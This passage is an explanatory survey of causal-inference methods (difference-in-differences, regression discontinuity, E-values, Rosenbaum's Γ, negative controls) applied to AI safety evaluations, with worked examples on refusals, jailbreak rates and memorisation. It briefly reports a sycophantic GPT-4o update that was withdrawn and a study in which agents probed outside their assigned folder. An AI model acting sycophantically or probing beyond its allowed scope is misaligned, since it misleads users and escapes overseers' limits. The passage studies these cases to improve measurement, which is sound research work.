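A user who leaves after a refusal may be a frustrated novelist or someone who has given up on building a weapon. Losing the novelist is a bad outcome, but the developer may have wanted the other user to leave. Continued use isn't a sign of safety either, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's persistent users show.

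The loss per refusal doesn't show which model drives away the most users, because models refuse at different rates. The first GPT-4 refused 4.1% of the risky prompts, and the November 2023 version refused 16.3%. Multiplying these rates by the loss per refusal gives a total loss of 0.7 points for the first version and 2.2 for the later one, although the loss per refusal was larger for the first version. The estimates also cover different prompts for each model, because each model refuses a different set.

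Kireyev argues that the loss from refusals depends on the users as well as the model, since the same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other. That is plausible, but chance could explain the gap, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.5 to 9.9 points if the samples are independent. An operator can use the method to estimate the loss from refusals among its own users. To study safety, researchers could keep the design and change the outcome, for example to whether the user later obtains the harmful information that the model first refused to give.

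### Matching users without a source of chance

Researchers can match conversations or users even when the treatment wasn't randomly assigned. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026), which used the same two collections as Kireyev and two others, found that users wrote longer replies and explored more after a model asked a thoughtful question, such as one about their assumptions. The researchers matched conversations by model family, broad topic and the user's earlier messages. Two conversations about writing can still involve very different requests, so the researchers call their results associations. They also decline to give a causal ranking of models by how often the models ask such questions, because the models had different users, topics and time periods.

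*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) studied a harm closer to safety, testing whether chatbots amplify delusional language. The treatment was a user's history, not a model. The researchers found 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and compared them with people who posted about cooking or engineering. They estimated each person's propensity score from the number, style and subject of their posts, then compared people within groups that had similar scores.

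Matching reduced the average standardised difference between the two sides from 0.30 to 0.10, which is usually good enough. But an average over hundreds of traits can be small even when one trait differs greatly. Shimgekar and colleagues also excluded one of their seven groups because it had too few control users. Their published totals don't fit this explanation, since the number of control users fell by 9,138 while the number of treatment users stayed the same.

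The Reddit users in the conversations were simulated. GPT-5-nano imitated each person from five posts and exchanged 34 turns with GPT-5, a Llama model and a Qwen model. A classifier then scored how delusional each simulated user's language was. The scores rose over the conversation for users with a history of delusion-related posts, and stayed level or fell for the others.

The rise in scores is a reason to test long conversations, but it doesn't show that chatbots cause delusions. Mental illness may have led people to post in those communities and may also have shaped the posts that GPT-5-nano imitated. Some of the control conversations came from logs of real people, so the two groups also differed in the source of their conversations. Every simulated user talked to an AI, so the scores might have risen in conversation with a friend too. They might also have risen because GPT-5-nano exaggerates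 the style it imitates.

The simulation is better suited to comparing models because the same simulated person can talk to all three. This rules out differences between users as an explanation, though real people may react differently from GPT-5-nano.

### Natural experiments inside a training run

Economists have two methods they can use when they can't randomise a treatment but know when or how it was assigned. Researchers have used both to study the training of a single language model. König and colleagues point out that the two groups being compared then share a training recipe, so differences between developers can't confound the comparison.

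Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used difference-in-differences to measure how much a model memorises its training texts. Memorisation matters for privacy because a model may repeat personal information. A model's predictions of a text improve after training on it, but they also improve because the model gets better at language in general. The method subtracts this general improvement, using texts that the model never trained on:

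memorisation = (after − before for trained texts) − (after − before for untrained texts).

Suppose a score for how well the model predicts text rises from 50 to 60 for the texts it was trained on and from 45 to 52 for the others. Memorisation then accounts for 10 − 7 = 3 points. The two groups can start at different levels, but they must satisfy the parallel trends assumption that both would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. The treatment must also have no effect before it happens.

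The researchers applied this to Pythia, a set of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the part of training they studied, the models had memorised texts from late in that part most strongly, so the researchers suggest placing sensitive texts early.

Regression discontinuity uses an arbitrary cutoff instead of a change over time. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025), the cutoff comes from the vocabulary of a language model, which contains the pieces of text that the model handles as single units. An algorithm ranks candidate pieces, for example by how often they occur, and keeps perhaps the first 32,000. Piece 32,000 and piece 32,001 are almost equally common, but only the first gets its own unit. A jump at the cutoff therefore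 measures the effect of inclusion:

effect = average outcome just inside the cutoff − average outcome just outside it.

Inclusion made a piece of text up to 17 times as probable in small models and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cutoff, and its result may not apply to pieces far from the cutoff.

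A safety filter that blocks every request with a risk score above 0.8 would create a similar cutoff. Researchers could compare what users do after scores of 0.79 and 0.81. But people who reword their requests until they get through would end up just below the cutoff, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

Both methods also assume that treating one unit doesn't affect another. König and colleagues warn that this is doubtful within a training run, because all the texts change the same model. The problem could be severe for safety training. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse half of a set of harmful requests and uses the other half for comparison. If the model learns to refuse harmful requests in general, it will refuse both halves equally often, and difference-in-differences will show no effect even though the training worked.

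### Updates, withdrawals and bans

When a model suddenly changes or disappears, its users get a new treatment they didn't choose. A US export control directive made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses this suspension to study whether the model helped programmers get their code accepted into projects. It compares the change among Fable 5 users with the change among programmers who had never used it. The best model still available was Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on a programming test.

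The design assumes that acceptance rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension. This would be wrong if Fable 5 users had postponed their hardest work until the model returned, because their remaining code would have been easier to accept. The suspension could also have affected the comparison group if the extra demand slowed Opus 4.8 for everyone. Access to Fable 5 later resumed, which allows a further check, since any effect of the suspension should then disappear.

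Researchers could also use the same suspension to study safety by counting security flaws in the accepted code. They would need to assume that other influences on flaws changed equally in both groups. Even then, they would measure the effect of losing access to Fable 5, not how Anthropic's models compare with another developer's.

Other studies have had to find a comparison group elsewhere.

| Study | Event | Comparison group | What it must assume |
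|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) | A counselling platform introduced an AI agent for everyone at once | Similar counsellors on another Chinese platform | Nothing else changed on only one of the platforms |
| *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) | A petition website launched an AI writing tool in the US, Britain and Canada | Australia, where earlier trends were similar | No election or campaign changed petitions in only some of the countries |

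Researchers can look for violations of parallel trends by pretending that the event happened on other dates. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for 66 dates when ChatGPT had not launched. For one group of posts, all 66 estimates were negative, and the estimate for the real launch fell within their range. That group was already drifting away from its comparison group, and in a simple analysis this older trend would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT. For informational questions, the paper's main subject, the false estimates centred on zero, which makes the comparison more credible. The test can't rule out the effect of another event on the launch date.

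Updates to a popular chatbot usually coincide with other changes. The timeline in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) includes OpenAI's withdrawal, on 29 April 2025, of an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI had added shopping to ChatGPT's search a day earlier and released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, less than two weeks before that. To isolate the effect of the withdrawal, researchers would need a group of users who got the other changes but kept the sycophantic version.

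Announcing a model's retirement in advance can also distort before-and-after comparisons. The references in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) include two OpenAI notices about retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, published on 29 January and 13 February 2026. Users who read the first notice could have changed their behaviour before the model was retired, so the last weeks before retirement may not reflect how they normally used it.

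*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* also quotes a post saying that ChatGPT may switch models during a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic. A person who chose GPT-4o might therefore have received another model's replies at the moments that matter most for safety. Researchers who went by the user's choice would wrongly attribute those replies to GPT-4o, so they would need logs that record which model wrote each reply.

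## Sensitivity analysis: how strong a hidden difference would have to be

Groups that were not randomly assigned may differ in ways nobody measured. Researchers can still calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain a result, then judge whether one that large is likely to exist.

### Cornfield's argument about smoking

The idea goes back to the dispute over smoking in the 1950s. Smokers got lung cancer far more often than nonsmokers, but the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) restates the reply that Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave in 1959. If smokers have nine times the risk of nonsmokers and smoking itself is harmless, then the factor responsible must be at least nine times as common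 among smokers as among nonsmokers.

Suppose that a fifth of nonsmokers carried Fisher's gene. Even if every smoker carried it and it caused every case of lung cancer, smokers would have only five times the risk of nonsmokers. Nobody had identified a factor nine times as common among smokers as nonsmokers, so Cornfield and colleagues concluded that confounding alone could not explain the association.

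### The E-value

Fisher's gene would have to be even more common among smokers if it only raised the risk of cancer and people without it could get cancer too. Let a be how many times as common a hidden trait is in one group as in the other, and b the factor by which it multiplies the risk. Suppose that smoking has no effect and that people without the trait have risk r. The trait distorts the comparison most when all smokers have it and a share 1/a of nonsmokers do. The smokers' risk is then br, and the nonsmokers' risk is

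(1/a) · br + (1 − 1/a) · r = r(a + b − 1)/a.

Dividing the first risk by the second gives

ab / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015) call this the bounding factor in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. They proved that hidden confounding of strength a and b can't inflate a risk ratio (one group's risk divided by the other's) by more than this factor, even if the confounding involves several traits.

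VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced the two numbers to one by asking how large a and b must be if they are equal. If both equal E, the bounding factor is E²/(2E − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² − 2RR · E + RR = 0, and the larger solution is the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

In a historical study of smoking, the risk ratio was 10.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.02 to 14.36. A gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 would meet Cornfield's condition. But its bounding factor is 5.63, so smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 1.9. The E-value is 20.95 for the estimate and 15.52 for the lower end of the interval.

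A small E-value can accompany a highly significant result. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding. Its link with less childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. Its link with less ovarian cancer had a larger p-value, 0.006, but also a larger E-value, 3.4. Safety benchmarks can produce results like the one for leukaemia because it is easy to generate many replies. With 100,000 replies from each of two model families, harmful-reply rates of 5% and 4% would differ by far more than chance could explain, but the E-value would be only 1.8.

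Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. In the study by Jiang and Colditz, agents that had opened unnecessary files had 1.96 times the odds of later probing outside their folder. If probing was rare enough for odds to approximate risks, the E-value is 3.3 for the estimate but only 1.4 for the lower end of the interval. A hidden trait with a fairly weak association with both behaviors could therefore make the result compatible with no effect.

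### An E-value for the jailbreaking gap

Applying the formula to CAISI's jailbreaking result shows how a large E-value can mislead. This calculation is an illustration and not part of CAISI's study. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of the malicious requests and the American models to 8%, so the risk ratio is 11.75 and

E = 11.75 + √(11.75 × 10.75) ≈ 23.

This E-value is higher than the one for smoking and lung cancer, although the evidence that country of origin made the difference is much weaker. With 50 requests on each side, the lower end of the confidence interval for the ratio would be about 4.6, and its E-value would still be 8.6.

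The E-value can mislead when a trait is present in all of one group and none of the other. R1-0528 has open weights. If all the American models in the test were closed, a has no upper limit, and the bounding factor approaches b. Openness would then only have to multiply the risk by 11.75, about half the E-value of 23, to explain the whole gap. The E-value formula still holds, because it gives the smallest possible value for the larger of a and b, and here a is far above 23. But 23 is the wrong threshold for judging whether openness raises the risk enough to explain the gap.

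The next table shows how the threshold depends on the share of the American replies that came from open models.

| Open models' share of American replies | a | Smallest b that explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 11.75 |
| 1% | 100 | 13.2 |
| 4.3% | 23 | 23 |
| 25% | 4 | None is large enough |

The last row assumes that the test gave equal weight to CAISI's four American models, including gpt-oss. Even if gpt-oss had produced every harmful American reply, its own rate would have been 32%, about a third of R1-0528's, and openness alone couldn't have explained the rest of the difference. Including one open American model would therefore have done more to rule out openness as the explanation than an E-value of 23 does.

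A factor of 11.75 isn't implausible for jailbreaking. The filters that may have protected the closed American models could account for it. When Yoon and colleagues altered Gemma 3 so that it rarely refused, its rate of unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts rose about 15-fold.

### Objections to E-values

E-values quickly became popular in medical research. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 516 of them in 87 papers published by the end of 2018. Researchers judged in only 14 of those papers that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, quote the survey's median E-values of 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the size of the E-value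 evidently had little to do with how worried they were about confounding.

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, warn that calculating E-values automatically can become an excuse for not thinking about confounding. Language models have since made the calculation even easier to automate. Xiang and colleagues found that three of four models reproduced all 11 published E-values in their test. The fourth, from DeepSeek, made small errors and answered that confounding could "possibly" explain each result, regardless of its E-value.

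A more technical objection is that a and b can be very large even when confounding hardly matters. Sjölander and Greenland showed this using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, comparing psychiatric diagnoses in those who had and hadn't used certain painkillers. They assumed that 14 measured traits, such as age and type of cancer, were the only confounders, so that they could calculate the true effect. The unadjusted risk ratio was 1.24 instead of the true 1.15, a bias of 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the actual values were at least 9.9 for a and 261 for b. The value of b was so large because b compares the most extreme combinations of traits, however rare, such as an old married man with a mild cancer and a young divorced woman with a severe one.

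A researcher who guessed a and b correctly would have concluded only that the true ratio was at least 0.13, which is almost uninformative. Adjusting for the five most influential traits reduced the bias to less than 1%, but the guaranteed minimum stayed below 1 until the researchers had adjusted for 11 traits. A large E-value may therefore give false reassurance, because a and b can easily exceed it, and a small one may cause needless alarm.

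VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, had already acknowledged that several confounders together could be very strong. They argue that researchers can usually accept a few percent of bias, and that a cruder version of the hidden traits, with fewer extreme categories, may be enough to get that close to the truth. This version would have smaller values of a and b. Sjölander and Greenland agree, but doubt that anyone can guess those values for a hypothetical simplification of traits nobody measured.

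Critics also point out that the E-value is just the risk ratio on another scale. VanderWeele and colleagues agree but reply that few people can do the conversion in their heads. But the E-value depends on which outcome we count. If we count the requests that models resisted (92% for the American models and 6% for R1-0528), the same jailbreaking data have an E-value of about 30 instead of 23.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020), VanderWeele and Mathur, who defend the method, recommend naming the likely hidden confounders and comparing the E-value with the strength of known influences on the outcome. They consider the method most useful when there is one known unmeasured confounder or researchers have adjusted for all the known ones. If there are three or four important unmeasured confounders, they think the data probably can't answer the question.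 Comparisons of model families usually fall into this last category because developers seldom disclose training data, filters and model size. E-values are better suited to comparing two groups of human raters who judge the same replies under the same instructions and differ in one obvious unmeasured respect, such as experience.

An E-value also doesn't measure how likely a strong enough confounder is. Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, tries to calculate this probability from an assumption about how common strong confounding is. For a study of pollution and high blood pressure with a risk ratio of 2.41 and an E-value of 4.25, this probability was about 0.4%. But Costa's model treats confounding as a single factor that multiplies the true ratio, so a factor of 2.41 is enough to explain the result, yet the calculation uses 4.25. Before any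 data, Costa's starting assumption gives a 0.4% probability of a factor above 4.25 and about an 8% probability of one above 2.41. The published probabilities therefore make the results look too secure.

### Matched pairs and Rosenbaum's Γ

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a sensitivity analysis for matched pairs. Suppose researchers pair users of model A with similar users of model B, and in 100 pairs exactly one user obtained dangerous instructions. In 70 of these pairs, it was the user of model B. Pairs in which both users or neither obtained them don't help to distinguish the models. If the models were equally safe and the users in each pair were equally likely to have chosen B, each of the 100 pairs would be like a coin toss. The user of model B would then be the one who obtained the instructions in 70 or more pairs about 4 times in 100,000.

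The users chose their own models, and someone with bad intentions may have preferred B. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which a hidden trait could make the odds of choosing B differ between two users in a pair. At Γ = 1, matching has worked perfectly, and both users are equally likely to choose B. At Γ = 1.5, one user might have a 50% chance of choosing B and the other a 60% chance.

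The analysis then assumes the worst, which is that the hidden trait also determines which of the two users obtains the instructions. If the models are equally safe, the chance that this user is the one with model B is at most

π = Γ / (1 + Γ).

The worst-case p-value is the probability of at least 70 such pairs out of 100 when each has probability π.

| Γ | π | Worst-case one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
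| 1 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 61.5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.28 |

The result holds for hidden confounding up to about Γ = 1.6. Beyond that, the p-value could exceed 0.05, and the data could then be consistent with the models being equally safe, though they wouldn't show that the models are. A hidden trait that doubles the odds of choosing B may have little to do with who obtains the instructions, in which case it would cause little bias.

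Kireyev reports that six of his 13 sufficiently precise estimates of how refusals affect users withstand values of Γ above 3. This is a good result, because only seven of the 13 were statistically significant to begin with. To overturn one of the six, a hidden trait would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal and also be strongly related to whether users leave. For example, if one of two seemingly similar prompts had a 16% chance of refusal, the other would need a chance of more than 36%.

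A threefold difference in the odds of refusal is unlikely between two nearly identical prompts but more plausible between prompts that are only roughly similar, because a prompt's content strongly influences whether a model refuses it. Γ covers only hidden confounding. The results could still be wrong if a user who seems to have left has opened a new conversation to try again, or if the AI judge misidentifies refusals.

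Such calculations still seem rare in AI safety evaluations. One reason may be that most evaluators send every model the same prompts, which makes the comparison look like an experiment even though the models differ in other ways.

### Outcomes that the claimed cause can't affect

Researchers can also check the data for signs of a hidden difference. *Machine learning for improving high-dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies*, a review of methods for medical records, describes negative controls as pairs of an exposure and an outcome with no known causal link. If the groups differ on such an outcome, something else must be responsible and may have affected the main result too.

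A chatbot's replies can't affect a user's opening message, so researchers who compare two model families in usage logs could use opening messages as a negative control. Suppose 4% of family B's conversations and 2% of family A's contain a harmful reply, and 6% of B's users and 3% of A's open with a malicious request. B evidently attracts more malicious users, which could account for the whole gap in harmful replies.

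A suitable control for evaluators is a question whose answer favouritism can't affect, such as whether a program crashed. If a developer's raters and outside raters disagree about crashes as often as about discriminatory replies, carelessness or unclear instructions are a more likely explanation than the developer's stake in the result.

A negative control works only if the hidden confounder would affect it and the claimed cause would not. Even if both groups of users send similar opening messages, B's users could still be more persistent after a refusal. A mathematics test is a doubtful control for safety training, because the training might lower mathematics scores too.

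A positive control is a known effect that the method should detect. According to the medical review, researchers rarely know how large the effect should be. But AI researchers can often create the effect themselves, as Gautam and colleagues did when they checked that their tool could distinguish models from copies altered to stop refusing.

### Repeating the analysis with other choices

Researchers can repeat an analysis with other reasonable choices, such as which replies to exclude or which characteristics to match on, and see whether the conclusion changes. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to writing up medical studies, gives the example of a contraceptive pill study that lacked data for 26% of the women who had died but only 3% of the living. The researchers recalculated the result under two extreme assumptions about which type of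 pill the missing users had taken.

The same approach works for the persuasion experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, in which up to 3.2% of the final answers were missing for each model. If all the missing participants had rejected Claude's position and accepted Grok's, Claude's lead would have shrunk from about 7 percentage points to 3.6, so missing answers alone can't explain the lead.

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of matching characteristics. It tests whether nine open models answer the questions they can and admit when they don't know. The researchers also examined whether models do better on questions they may have seen in training, which they labelled as high or low risk using signs such as how well known the subject is. High-risk questions also differ in other ways, so the researchers matched them with low-risk ones on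 subject area, question type and "zone", a category based on how prominent the subject is and whether the researchers had reworded the question.

The table gives accuracy on high-risk questions minus accuracy on low-risk ones, in percentage points, for four of the models.

| Model | No matching | Subject area only (105 per group) | Zone only (59 per group) | All three (10 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
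| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.3 | 8.6 | −10.2 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 19.9 | 8.6 | 42.4 | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.2 | 19.0 | −1.7 | −10.0 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | −43.5 | −2.9 | −79.7 | 0.0 |

For Qwen3.5, the difference changes sign when the researchers match on zone instead of subject area. Chance could explain this reversal, because the 95% confidence interval for the zone match, −27.1 to 6.8, includes zero. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in Mistral's difference, because its intervals do not overlap (−4.8 to 18.1 with subject matching and 23.7 to 50.8 with zone matching).

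The large differences in the zone column probably come from the questions' subjects. FLAN-T5-XL scored 73% on commonsense questions and 2% on trivia, while Mistral scored 31% and 78%. If the low-risk questions were mostly about common sense and the high-risk ones mostly trivia, matching on zone alone would make FLAN-T5-XL look much worse on high-risk questions and Mistral much better, regardless of what either model had seen in training.

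Matching on all three characteristics removes this problem but leaves only ten questions per group, out of 194 low-risk and 531 high-risk ones, so a single answer changes a group's accuracy by 10 points. Meng and colleagues publish all the versions and conclude that the data show no stable effect. If they had published only one, readers might have believed that Mistral does 42 points better on high-risk questions, or 10 points worse.

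The overall ranking of the models was more stable. Meng and colleagues varied the credit a model got for admitting ignorance from half to one and a half times the credit for a correct answer. The top three models stayed in the same order, and only the fourth and fifth changed places at the upper end of the table.

Agreement among many versions of an analysis is evidence only that the result doesn't depend on the choices that were varied. Gringras tests 384 combinations of analysis choices to see whether his findings depend on them, but every combination uses answers from the same six models. Likewise, if all the American models in CAISI's jailbreaking test were closed, hundreds of reanalyses could all show a difference between countries that was actually due to openness.
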